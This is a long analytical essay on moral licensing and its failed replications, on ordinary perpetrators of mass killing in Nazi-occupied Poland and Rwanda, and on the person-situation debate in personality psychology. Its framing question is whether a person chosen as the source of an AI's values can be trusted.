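Moral licensing is the claim that a good deed makes a person more likely to act badly afterwards. The evidence for it once looked impressive, but much of it has not held up in larger studies. Anyone choosing a person as the source of an AI's values would probably start with people who have a long record of good conduct. If the effect is real, that record might itself be a risk, because someone who has done a great deal of good might feel entitled to do some harm.

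### Hiring for a cement company

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) brought moral licensing to prominence with three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In the first, one group marked five statements about "most" women as right or wrong, such as "Most women are not really smart". A second group marked the same statements about "some" women, and a third saw no statements. The "most" versions are easier to reject, and students rejected an average of 4.15 of them, compared with 2.49 of the "some" versions.

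All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had read the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who had read the "some" statements and 4.6 for those who had read none. Another 39 men only judged how ambiguous the statements were, and the "most" wording did not make them favour a man for the job. So the effect seems to have come from rejecting the statements, not just reading them. The wording made no difference to women's ratings, perhaps because the statements had insulted them.

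In the second experiment, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The best-qualified applicant was a white woman, a black man or a white man, depending on the group, and most students chose that person. The students then answered either the cement company question or a similar one about a police force with racist officers. Those whose best-qualified applicant had been a woman or a black man leaned further towards a man for the cement company or a white officer for the police force (4.8, against 4.4 for the others).

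Monin and Miller point out that picking the best applicant is hardly a good deed. The later "bad" behaviour was mild too, far less serious than giving a stranger what might be a dangerous shock. Both scenarios included a practical reason to prefer a man or a white officer. Monin and Miller think credentials can free well-meaning people to say what they believe, as well as help bigots get away with prejudice.

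### Credit with oneself or a reputation with others?

One explanation of licensing is that behaving well makes someone more secure in seeing herself as a good person, which lets her do something questionable afterwards. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, distinguish two ways this could work. She might know that the later act is wrong but feel that she has enough moral credit to offset it. Or the good deed might serve as a credential that changes how she sees the later act. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman can tell himself that preferring a man this time isn't sexist.

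The other explanation is that people with a good reputation can relax a little without losing it, because observers seem to judge them less harshly. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites evidence that people condemn a hit-and-run driver less if they know he has helped the homeless. People may also try to secure this leniency in advance. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that participants who expected to turn down a black job applicant first tried to establish that they weren't racist, although they may have been reassuring themselves as much as anyone else.

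If licensing works through self-image, it should occur whether or not anyone is watching, because a person always knows about her own good deeds. If it works through reputation, it should weaken or disappear when nobody is watching, or when the observer doesn't know about the good deed.

Monin and Miller tested this in their third experiment, with 30 students. Some answered the police question for a second experimenter, who supposedly wouldn't find out that they had just hired a black applicant. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9) and higher than students who had hired a white applicant (4.2). This result favours the self-image explanation, but only nine students were in the group with two experimenters. In a follow-up with 191 people, licensing was about equally strong whether people avoided prejudice because of their own convictions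 or because of what others might think, which is also hard to explain by reputation alone.

### When one good deed leads to another

Much older research points to moral consistency, in which one good act makes the next more likely. The classic example is the foot-in-the-door effect. Monin and Miller describe how people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were later more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. The usual explanation is that people infer what sort of person they are from what they have done, and then try to live up to it.

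Monin and Miller suggest that the effect depends on which act changes how the other looks. Someone who helps when it is easy and refuses when it is hard seems to help only when it suits them, so refusing would spoil the earlier good deed. But if the later act is ambiguous, the good deed makes it look more innocent. Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, argue instead that concrete thoughts about one's good deeds lead to licensing, while abstract thoughts about being a moral person lead to consistency. According to Ferguson and colleagues, when Rotella and Barclay (2020) retested part of this work in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than people who recalled something neutral.

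The same task can even produce opposite results. Ferguson and colleagues describe a task in which people write about themselves using words such as "generous" and "fair". It reduced donations to charity in one team's experiments, made people more helpful in another's, and had no effect in a third's. Neither licensing nor consistency is much use for predicting what a person will do until someone can say in advance which result to expect.

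### From 0.31 towards zero

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of $d = 0.31$, only slightly smaller than the average bystander effect. Suppose one group of people does a good deed, another does something neutral, and both then get a chance to cheat. If cheating follows a bell curve in each group, an effect of this size means that the two groups overlap by about 88%. A randomly chosen person from the first group would cheat more than a randomly chosen person from the second about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the good deed made no difference.

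A study needs roughly 330 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Half of the samples that Ferguson and colleagues later collected had 84 people or fewer, which gives less than a one in three chance of detecting it. When studies are this small, the ones that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect.

Larger replications gave much weaker results. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) repeated the writing task that had reduced donations. The original studies had only 14 to 17 people per group and found effect sizes of about 0.6. None of the three replications, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, found licensing, and the average effect size across the old and new studies was 0.07. A project across many laboratories, with 3,134 participants, did reproduce Monin and Miller's effect,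 but at 0.15 instead of the original 0.87. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 people. It found almost no effect for ethnicity. For gender it found the opposite of licensing, with effect sizes between 0.38 and 0.50, because people who had been able to hire a woman were then less inclined to favour a man.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct the average effect for publication bias. When null results go unpublished, small published studies show larger effects than big ones. The first method fits a line to this pattern and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error, which gave an effect of −0.05. The second estimates how likely a null result is to be published and uses that to adjust the average, which gave 0.18. They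 warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

Another problem with earlier meta-analyses is that they included only studies in which the researchers had predicted licensing. Ferguson and colleagues dropped that restriction in 2024 and combined 217 results from more than 31,000 people. In foot-in-the-door studies that asked people for help, they found consistency, with an effect of 0.44. In the remaining studies, licensing averaged 0.11. It was reliable only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating (0.25), and not when it was a chance to do good, such as giving to charity. This is odd, because giving less is easier to excuse than cheating, so a good deed should license it more. Ferguson and colleagues accept that current theories don't readily explain their results.

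They also found that people who had behaved badly tended to make up for it if they were then offered a chance to do good (0.27). They found no reliable tendency to keep behaving badly. This doesn't necessarily count against the idea that each shock in Milgram's experiment committed participants to the next, because his participants repeated the same act with increasingly strong shocks, whereas these experiments usually follow the first act with a separate task.

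*Moral Licensing*, a slide presentation by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes the most direct check on the literature. They repeated a random sample of published studies online, with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing and 4% consistency. In the replications, 8% (two findings, one only marginally significant) showed licensing, 20% (five findings) showed consistency and 72% showed neither. Even if there were no real effects, 25 tests would produce about one false positive, so the two licensing results are very weak evidence of licensing. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five consistency results.

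### Does licensing need an audience?

Donnelly and colleagues may have found so little partly because all their replications were online. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) suggest that licensing depends on reputation, and that researchers lost the effect when they moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet because a person answering alone at a screen has little reputation to protect. To test this, they gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had two coders rate how closely participants were watched. Giving answers directly to the experimenter counted as explicit observation, and working in a shared room counted as some observation. The coders could rate most of the experiments.

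| Observation | Results | Participants | Average effect ($g$) | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If behaving well made people's consciences more lenient, they should behave worse in private too, but after correction there is no sign of that on average. The remaining effect looks more like reputation management, in which people who have shown an observer that they are decent then make less effort in front of that observer. They may not be behaving worse than usual. People tend to behave better when watched, so the comparison group may have been making a special effort to look good, while those who had already shown they were decent could go back to normal.

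The finding that licensing is absent in private is the better supported of the two, because it rests on far more people and agrees with the large online replications. It also fits the first two failed replications by Blanken and colleagues, which took place in a laboratory but where participants filled in questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles. Still, results varied widely between the unobserved studies, so the average could be zero even if some showed licensing and others showed consistency. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive.

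The estimate of 0.51 for observed participants is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and one of six alternative analyses slightly favored no effect. The 11 results come from about 50 people each, and a study of that size reaches significance only if it finds an effect of around 0.57 or more. Selective publication alone could therefore produce a high average, and it is hard to correct for this with so few results. Studies with an observer may also differ from the others in ways that nobody coded.

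Experiments that varied the audience directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. Monin and Miller found licensing even when the second experimenter didn't know about the good deed. Ferguson and colleagues describe one study in which licensing occurred only when both acts were public, and another in which it occurred only when the second act was private. The two licensing findings in Donnelly and colleagues' audit also came from online replications, and both concerned dishonest or immoral acts, the kind for which Ferguson and colleagues found licensing most reliable. Reputation is the best available explanation of the overall pattern, but it still needs to be tested in a large preregistered experiment that varies only whether participants are watched.

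Moral licensing therefore adds very little to the case that ordinary people do serious wrong under pressure. Someone choosing a template has no good reason to fear that a candidate's past good deeds will make her more likely to do harm. But if the reputation account is right, she may have done some of those deeds to impress whoever was watching, and those are poor evidence of what she values.

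## Were the perpetrators of mass killing ordinary people?

No experiment can test whether people will kill under pressure, so evidence about the gravest wrongs has to come from history. One of the most closely studied cases is Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that shot Jews in occupied Poland and forced many more onto trains to a death camp. Its commander gave the men an explicit chance to stay out of their first massacre. Investigators later interrogated 210 of them, so historians know an unusual amount about who took that chance.

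### Who were the men?

In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) used those interrogations to describe the battalion. The rank and file averaged 39 years old, and the army considered them too old for the front. More than 60% were working class, many of them dockers and truck drivers, and most of the rest worked in sales or offices. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, and most came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

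About a quarter of the men belonged to the Nazi Party, a high share for a mostly working-class group. In *Ordinary Men* (2024), a reprint of the last chapter of his 1992 book, Browning suspects that the police preferred party members when they drafted reservists, though no document shows it. He finds no sign that anyone chose the men for killing. Theirs was the only kind of unit available. He bases his case for calling them ordinary on how the police recruited them, since nobody had given them psychological tests.

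### The offer at Józefów

On 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at the village of Józefów with orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the other Jews there, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander, told his men this with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the orders, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

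One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others followed, so between 2% and 3% of the battalion accepted the offer immediately. More men avoided or stopped shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy, and several fired once or a few times and then asked to stop. Most men kept shooting until dusk. Browning estimates that over the battalion's time in Poland, perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

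That estimate relies on what men under investigation said two decades later, when each had a strong reason to claim that he hadn't fired, so the true share of refusers may be lower. On the other hand, Trapp offered the choice without warning, at dawn, in front of the men's comrades, and addressed it to the older ones. Some later claimed not to have heard it. Those circumstances might excuse a man for failing to respond at first, but they can't explain why he kept shooting all day while others asked to stop and were allowed to. At least one sergeant repeated the offer to his men before they went to the forest, and none of them accepted.

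### How conduct changed afterwards

Over the following months, the battalion mostly cleared ghettos and put people on trains to Treblinka. Auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the most brutal work. The policemen later described these operations with little sense of having taken part, and many said they had only stood in the cordon. But they also carried out more shootings and went on what they called "Jew hunts", patrols that killed anyone found hiding in the forests. Some men who had been horrified at Józefów now volunteered.

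Few of the policemen had been in combat, so Browning concludes that brutalisation was an effect of the killing and not its cause. Unlike Milgram's participants, who worked up from a mild shock, the policemen began with a massacre. Gradual commitment may explain why killing became easier for them, but it can't explain the killing on the first day.

Men who refused to shoot faced little punishment. Browning describes a reserve lieutenant who asked for another assignment the night before Józefów and later told Trapp he would take no part in such actions unless explicitly ordered. Trapp protected him, and the lieutenant returned to Hamburg within months and was later promoted. Another man who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion. Officers usually left such men out of firing squads, although one vengeful officer assigned a man to a squad because he had not yet shot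 anyone.

Even the lieutenant, whom Browning calls Buchmann, once gave in and led his men to a killing site. This was shortly before he went home, when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police were giving the orders. Although he was the battalion's most outspoken critic, his refusals depended partly on having a commander who would back him.

### Why did so few step out?

*Those Who Said "No!"* (Kitterman, 1988) reports that German soldiers and police commonly believed during the war that disobeying an order would endanger their lives or their families. Yet according to Browning, in hundreds of postwar trials no defendant or lawyer documented a case of anyone being punished this way for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Men in other units may have sincerely feared such punishment, but in Battalion 101 Trapp had removed most grounds for that fear before the shooting began.

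Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not any one man took part, so anyone who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. He also risked being shunned in a hostile country where he had nobody else. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to shoot, not that shooting was wrong, and so avoided reproaching their comrades. One man who shot said he had not wanted the others to think him a coward.

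Milgram had tested something similar. In one version of his experiment, a participant and two actors each proposed a shock level, and the experimenter told them to use the lowest. The participant could therefore keep the shocks mild, whatever the actors proposed. When the actors proposed one step more each time, participants on average chose a level about halfway between no increase and matching the actors. Browning concedes that this was still very different from Józefów, because the actors were strangers rather than comrades.

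He also notes that Zimbardo's guards divided much as the policemen did, with only a few holding back. The resemblance adds little, because only two guards held back and he was writing long before the evidence of coaching came out.

Circumstances seem to have helped people do right as well as wrong. Buchmann owned a family lumber business and another refuser had his own workshop, and both said they could refuse because they didn't need a career in the police.

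### Did they kill because they believed in it?

Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, studied the same interrogations and rejected this account in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the policemen killed Jews because they thought it was right. He distrusted the men's self-serving claims of reluctance, and stressed their cruelty and how many of them volunteered. He attributed their distress at Józefów to revulsion at blood rather than moral objection.

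The men's silence about antisemitism can't show which of the two historians is right, because the interrogators hardly asked about it and a suspect who admitted to racial hatred would have helped a German prosecutor prove murder. Browning himself leaves the question open.

The men's conduct is better evidence. Most of the policemen at Józefów avoided shooting infants, against orders, and witnesses later described men who let people escape when no one was watching. Men who thought the killing was right would have had less reason to hold back. One policeman asked to be relieved after learning that his second victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel. He seems to have cared about nationality in a way that a consistent racial antisemite would not. Goldhagen's explanation, based on German culture, also can't account for the auxiliaries, who were Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians. They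 may have had antisemitic beliefs of their own, and they had strong reason to want to stay out of the prison camps.

Browning also examined the surviving training materials. In about two hundred issues of the police's weekly circulars, he found only two articles devoted entirely to Jews, and nothing in the material prepared men to kill women and children. This counts against the idea that training turned the men into killers. It is weaker evidence against Goldhagen, who was writing about a whole culture. Browning also accepts that years of propaganda made it easier to exclude Jews from any sense of human obligation.

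Browning's explanation fits the first day better, when most of the men were plainly distressed. It doesn't explain the later volunteers as well, because nobody needed to volunteer to keep his comrades' respect. Some may have come to enjoy killing, and others may have adopted beliefs that made sense of what they had already done.

### Was Eichmann a thoughtless bureaucrat?

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe and stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial and coined the phrase "the banality of evil". She saw him as a shallow man who spoke in clichés, cared about his career and could not think from anyone else's point of view. Many readers took him as the model of a person who does enormous harm without hatred.

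Later historians had records that Arendt mostly lacked. David Cesarani argues in his 2004 biography that Eichmann had not always been a fanatic but chose to become a committed perpetrator. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on his recorded conversations with other Nazis in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he boasted of his work and regretted that the regime had not killed more Jews. She concludes that he was largely performing when he presented himself at his trial as a dull official.

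Eichmann had an audience to impress in Argentina too, so what he said there should also be read with some caution. But he had a much stronger motive to disguise his beliefs when he was on trial for his life. Arendt may still have been right that people can do great evil without hatred, and some of Trapp's policemen are more likely examples of this than Eichmann.

### How many people took part in Rwanda?

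Over about 100 days in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Rogall estimates that civilians made up about 85% of the perpetrators. Some officials have claimed there were three million perpetrators, more than the entire adult population of the Hutu majority.

Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, gave a far lower figure. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, most of them chosen at random, and asked how many people had joined in their attack and from how wide an area. On average, 22 attackers came from each of the country's smallest administrative units. Multiplying by the 5,852 units where he thinks genocide occurred gives about 129,000. After adding soldiers and allowing for changes in the groups over time, he estimates 175,000 to 210,000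 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. The allowance for changing groups is his own informed guess and raises the total by roughly half.

Court records lead to a similar estimate. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials in local courts and found that 229,000 to 234,000 people had been convicted of violence. Even if all of them were Hutu men of that age, they would be no more than 19% of the group as Straus counts it. The political scientist Omar McDoom puts the share higher, at one in four adult Hutu men, counting everyone who organised or committed at least one act of violence, according to LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* (2021).

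Too many people took part for a rare mental disorder to explain it. In a survey of prisoners, McDoom found that perpetrators differed little from other people, except that they were overwhelmingly men and somewhat younger. He later realised that many of the most committed killers were dead or still free, so a prison sample makes perpetrators look more ordinary than they were. Interviews outside prison led him to distinguish extremists, opportunists and conformists.

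It is unclear how much of the killing was done by a small core. Straus's interviewees admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 civilians killed at that rate, they would account for about a quarter of the deaths, and 20,000 soldiers and zealots would account for the rest. But people who confess to joining an attack may still understate how many they killed. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found much less concentration in the court records, with 11% of people responsible for 25% of violent crimes, though this measures crimes rather than deaths.

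At least three in four Hutu men took no part in the violence, but many of them may never have faced any pressure to resist. McDoom's *Who kills?* (2011) mapped where 2,557 residents of one community lived. Those within 300 metres of a killer were more likely to take part, and someone living alone at the top of a hill was far less likely to join. LSE reports that killers also had much larger social networks than people who stayed out of the violence. Neighbours may have recruited or threatened one another, or heard sooner about chances to loot, and a map can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that the pressure never reached many of those who did nothing, whereas every man at Józefów had to choose whether to take part.

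### What the killers say about their motives

For *Understanding Individual Motivations and Desistance*, Caspar (2024) interviewed 49 former perpetrators from Rwanda and 51 former members of the Khmer Rouge, the movement that carried out mass killings in Cambodia in the 1970s. The vast majority named obedience to authority as a main reason they took part, and many mentioned the influence of the group. In *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024), she adds coercion, fear for one's life and hateful propaganda. Scull, Mbonyingabo and Kotb (2016) interviewed 17 convicted Hutu men for *Transforming ordinary people into killers* and also found fear, along with discriminatory messages from early in life.

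"I followed orders" is hard to trust as an explanation because it is also a defence. *To understand perpetrators, we must care about them*, an OpenGlobalRights essay by someone who has interviewed war criminals, lists it among the stock stories they tell when they feel judged. *‘Who Was I to Stop the Killing?’* (Anderson, 2017) examines how Rwandan perpetrators reframe what they did in ways that neutralise their guilt. Straus (2018), looking back on his career, admits that something in what perpetrators tell him "does not add up".

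Lawfare reports that Caspar thinks we should believe people who say they were just following orders. In her experiments, people felt less responsible for shocks they gave under orders, so it is plausible that many who say this are sincere. But a person can sincerely feel less responsible and still be wrong about why he acted. Milgram noticed that people would rather say they obeyed than say they conformed, because only obedience seems to absolve them. That makes the policemen who admitted fearing their comrades' contempt more credible. Most of Caspar's interviewees concede that they would not have stopped unless an outside army had intervened, and this is also more credible because it does not excuse them.

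In Rwanda, the claim of coercion also has independent support. Straus notes that attackers killed Hutu who refused to participate, a danger that Trapp's men did not face. Fear could combine with loyalty and belief. According to Science News, the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found that accused perpetrators were 34.7 years old on average, and Hutu men in their thirties joined partly because they saw defending their communities as an adult duty. Such a man might believe the propaganda that Tutsi were a threat, want to protect his neighbours and fear what those same neighbours would do if he stayed at home. Neither he nor an interviewer could easily tell which of these motives led him to join.

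### Were rescuers a different kind of person?

For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis and 126 people from the same countries who had not. The rescuers more often felt responsible for people outside their own group, and tended to describe closer family ties and parents who reasoned with them instead of relying on punishment. The interviews took place about forty years after the war, so a lifetime of being honoured as a rescuer, or of not having been one, may have affected what people remembered.

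The same interviews also showed that about two thirds of the rescuers had first helped because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish re-analysed the data in 2000 and found that being asked made a large difference to whether people helped, and that almost everyone in the sample who was asked had agreed. That rate is high partly because rescuers were far more common in the sample than in the population. People who refused also had good reason not to mention it.

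Luck only partly determined who was asked to help. A fugitive's life depended on choosing well, so she would approach someone who already seemed kind and discreet. Character could therefore have influenced both who was asked and who agreed, and the interviews can't show how much rescuers and bystanders already differed. Some people who did nothing might have helped if someone had asked. Most candidates for the source of an AI's values are equally untested, since nobody has ever asked them to hide or shoot a fugitive.

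## How much of bad conduct comes from the situation and how much from the person?

Major Trapp made his offer to the whole battalion, and only about a dozen men took it at once. A lasting trait may have set them apart, or something about that morning may have. A single occasion can't show which, so researchers need to observe the same people in several situations. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this with schoolchildren in the 1920s, and psychologists argued about their results for decades.

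### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

Hartshorne and May gave more than 10,000 children opportunities to cheat, steal and lie, without letting them know that anyone was checking. They tested each kind of dishonesty in several ways, such as giving a child the chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in a classroom. Krahe's *Situation cognition and coherence in personality* reports that the average correlations between the different measures ranged from −0.003 to 0.312, so knowing how a child did on one measure was little or no help in guessing how the child did on another.

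Hartshorne and May concluded that these acts did not come from a lasting trait of dishonesty. They thought one should predict whether a child would cheat by looking at what the situation encouraged.

Gordon Allport, a psychologist who defended the idea of traits, objected in 1937 that lying and stealing may not mean the same thing to a child. Krahe gives the example of a child who lies to avoid punishment but never steals because she has plenty of pocket money. Her reasons are stable, and she looks inconsistent only to a researcher who treats both acts as measures of honesty. Allport also pointed out that correlations across a large group show how children rank against each other, not whether any one child follows a pattern. A boy who cheats whenever he is afraid of failing, and never otherwise, would be predictable to anyone who knew this about him.

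Both objections are fair, although the first is weaker when both acts are stealing money. They are little help to someone who has to predict what a child will do without knowing the child's private reasons. Burton re-analysed the data in 1963 and found some general tendency towards honesty, but much of the variation still depended on the particular test.

### Mischel's ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel extended the argument to personality as a whole. People's scores on personality questionnaires nearly always had a correlation of between 0.20 and 0.30 with other measures, such as what they did. Mischel called this the "personality coefficient". Funder quotes the passage in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009) and adds that Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40.

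Psychologists who took Mischel's side became known as situationists. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, David Funder breaks their argument into three steps. They argue that personality predicts behaviour only up to a low limit, that situations must therefore matter more, and that people are therefore wrong to explain each other's conduct by character. Funder is one of the argument's main critics, but he is right that the second step doesn't follow from the first. A correlation of 0.30 means that a trait accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour ($0.3^2 = 0.09$). The other 91% includes the effects of the situation, but also those of other traits, mood, luck and measurement error.

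A correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 may also be close to the most that any single cause could achieve. Funder cites Ahadi and Diener, who pointed out that the limit follows from behaviour having many causes. If $k$ independent causes contribute equally to an act and nothing else affects it, each correlates with it at

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Each cause correlates with the act at 0.41 when there are six such causes, and at 0.30 when there are eleven. The same limit applies to a feature of the situation.

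### Famous situations on the same scale

In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer applied Mischel's standard to situations by converting the results of some of the best-known experiments in social psychology to correlations. Ignoring the signs, the correlation with helping was 0.39 for hurry in the Good Samaritan experiment and 0.38 for the number of bystanders in the seizure experiment. In Milgram's work, the correlation with obedience was 0.42 for how isolated the victim was and 0.36 for how close the authority was. All four are close to the limit that was supposed to show that personality hardly matters.

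Anyone can repeat the exercise with the counts that Haslam and colleagues list for each of Milgram's conditions. When two groups are the same size and each person either obeys or doesn't,

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who obeyed in each group and $\bar{p}$ is the share who obeyed overall. In the baseline version, where the learner cried out from the next room, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts. When the participant had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate, 12 of 40 did. This gives

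$$r = \frac{0.625 - 0.30}{2\sqrt{0.4625 \times 0.5375}} \approx 0.33$$

Touching the victim cut obedience from 62.5% to 30%, which few people would call a weak effect. Yet a personality test that correlated with obedience at 0.33 would separate people just as well. If a group had the same overall rate of obedience, and half of it scored high on the test and half scored low, 62.5% of one half would obey and 30% of the other.

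Not every situational effect is this modest. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, only one of the 40 went to 450 volts, and the comparison with the baseline gives

$$r = \frac{0.625 - 0.025}{2\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675}} \approx 0.64$$

This is well above Mischel's limit, even after Nisbett raised it. Whether an experimenter in the room told people to continue predicted their behavior much better than personality questionnaires usually do.

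These experiments are famous, though, and experiments tend to become famous because their effects are large. W. W. Norton's chapter cites a review by Richard and colleagues in which the average situational effect in social psychology was 0.21, and about two thirds of the effects fell between 0.06 and 0.36. The bystander effect was 0.38 in the original experiment but about 0.17 in Fischer and colleagues' meta-analysis. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), Funder and Ozer warn that a correlation of 0.40 or more is probably "a gross overestimate" that will rarely hold up in a large sample. Only one of the figures they used against Mischel in 1983 is that high, though the others come close. The warning also applies to personality studies that report such correlations.

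The design of experiments also favours situational explanations, as Krahe explains. Researchers assign people to groups at random so that differences between individuals cancel out. They then look for changes in behaviour between conditions, and if they find none, they tend to attribute this to a weak manipulation rather than to people's stable habits.

According to Funder's chapter, a correlation of 0.40 gives 70% correct predictions, against 50% for guessing. The 70% figure is somewhat generous, because it assumes that people divide into two equal halves on both the test and the behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, somebody who scores above average on the test has about a 63% chance of being above average on the behaviour.

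### From one act to an average

People vary from day to day, so one act is a poor guide to what somebody is generally like. An average over many acts is better, because the accidents of particular days tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If single acts correlate with each other at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ acts is

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

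Reliability here means how closely the average would correlate with another average, taken over $k$ different acts of the same kind. Suppose that single honest or dishonest acts correlate at only 0.2, which is within the range that Hartshorne and May found. For 20 acts,

$$R = \frac{20 \times 0.2}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} = \frac{4}{4.8} \approx 0.83$$

So a teacher who ranked children by their honesty on 20 occasions would get nearly the same ranking from 20 other occasions. Children can differ quite stably in honesty even when the correlations between single acts are low.

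A reliable average is still a poor guide to what a child will do next. The correlation between the average of $k$ past acts and one new act is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\left(1 + (k-1)\,r\right)/k}}$$

For the same 20 acts, this comes to 0.41. Observing more acts would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. People do differ in lasting ways, as Mischel's critics argued, but the situationists were right that these differences are of limited use for predicting a single act.

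Funder argues that someone choosing a roommate or an employee mostly needs to know how the person behaves in general. For a value template, a single act may matter more, because a powerful AI might do serious harm by going badly wrong just once. The formula also assumes that the new act happens in the same kinds of situations as the old ones. Twenty honest days in an office are some evidence of how a person will behave on the twenty-first, but much weaker evidence of what she would do if someone in authority ordered her to hurt a stranger.

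### Why there is no single percentage

Researchers can calculate how much of bad conduct comes from the situation and how much from the person, for example 70% and 30%. But each result holds only for the people and situations they studied.

Suppose customers receive $10 too much change, and differences between them account for 4 units of the variance in how much they keep. Differences between situations (such as a queue or an empty shop) account for another 4 units, and everything else accounts for 8. The situation's share is then 4 of 16 units, or 25%. If researchers recruit only monks, who differ less from each other, the customers' contribution might fall to 1 unit, which would raise the situation's share to 31%. If they study ordinary customers but only on quiet mornings, the situation's contribution might fall to 1 unit and its share to 8%. In both cases, a queue would still have the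 same effect on any given customer.

Milgram's data leave just as much room to choose a comparison that makes situations look all-powerful or feeble. Comparing the version in which another person pressed the switch (37 of 40 obeyed) with the one in which participants chose the shock level themselves (1 of 40) gives a correlation of 0.90 between situation and obedience, which is 81% of the variation. Comparing Milgram's first version (26 of 40) with the baseline (25 of 40) gives a correlation of 0.03.

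The percentages also leave out the effect of anything that is the same for everyone. All the policemen at Józefów had the same orders and the same offer, so these explain none of the difference between the men who shot and the men who didn't. Yet without the orders, nobody would have shot anyone. Funder calls it a mistake to treat persons and situations as if one could matter more only when the other matters less.

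Some bad conduct depends on the combination of person and situation. For example, one bookkeeper might falsify accounts for a director but never for a friend, while a colleague does it for a friend but never for a director. Each gives in to half of the requests, and each kind of request succeeds half of the time. Knowing only who was asked or only who did the asking therefore doesn't help predict whether a request will succeed, but knowing both is enough to predict it every time. Allport's boy who cheats only when he fears failure is a similar case.

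### A trait as a spread of behaviour

The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is best described by how often a person behaves in each of a range of ways. On this view, an honest person's behaviour varies a good deal from one occasion to the next, but her average level of honesty is higher than most people's and stays much the same from month to month. A full description of the trait would include the width and shape of the spread as well as the average.

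This picture helps explain how both sides could find support for their views. Suppose researchers score honesty from 0 to 100 on many occasions. Anna averages 70 and Ben averages 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. If their scores follow bell curves and vary independently, Ben will score higher than Anna on about one occasion in four, so a researcher who sees each of them once could easily rank them in the wrong order. If the researcher averages 20 occasions for each, the chance of that mistake is less than one in a thousand.

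The spread matters most for rare and serious failures. Carla also averages 70, but with a standard deviation of 20. Anna would score below 40 about once in 740 occasions, and Carla about once in 15. Friends describing their usual behaviour could truthfully give both women the same reference.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed describing a person by a list of "if... then" statements, such as "if at home, then sociable" and "if at work, then unsociable". Statements like "if a director puts pressure on her, she backdates the invoice" would be the most useful to know about a template, but they are hard to establish. Funder reports that Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff tracked people's behaviour across the contexts of their lives in 2008 and found a stability of around 0.80 for their general tendencies, but only about 0.30 for their individual patterns of response to particular situations. Some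 of what looks like a personal pattern is chance variation.

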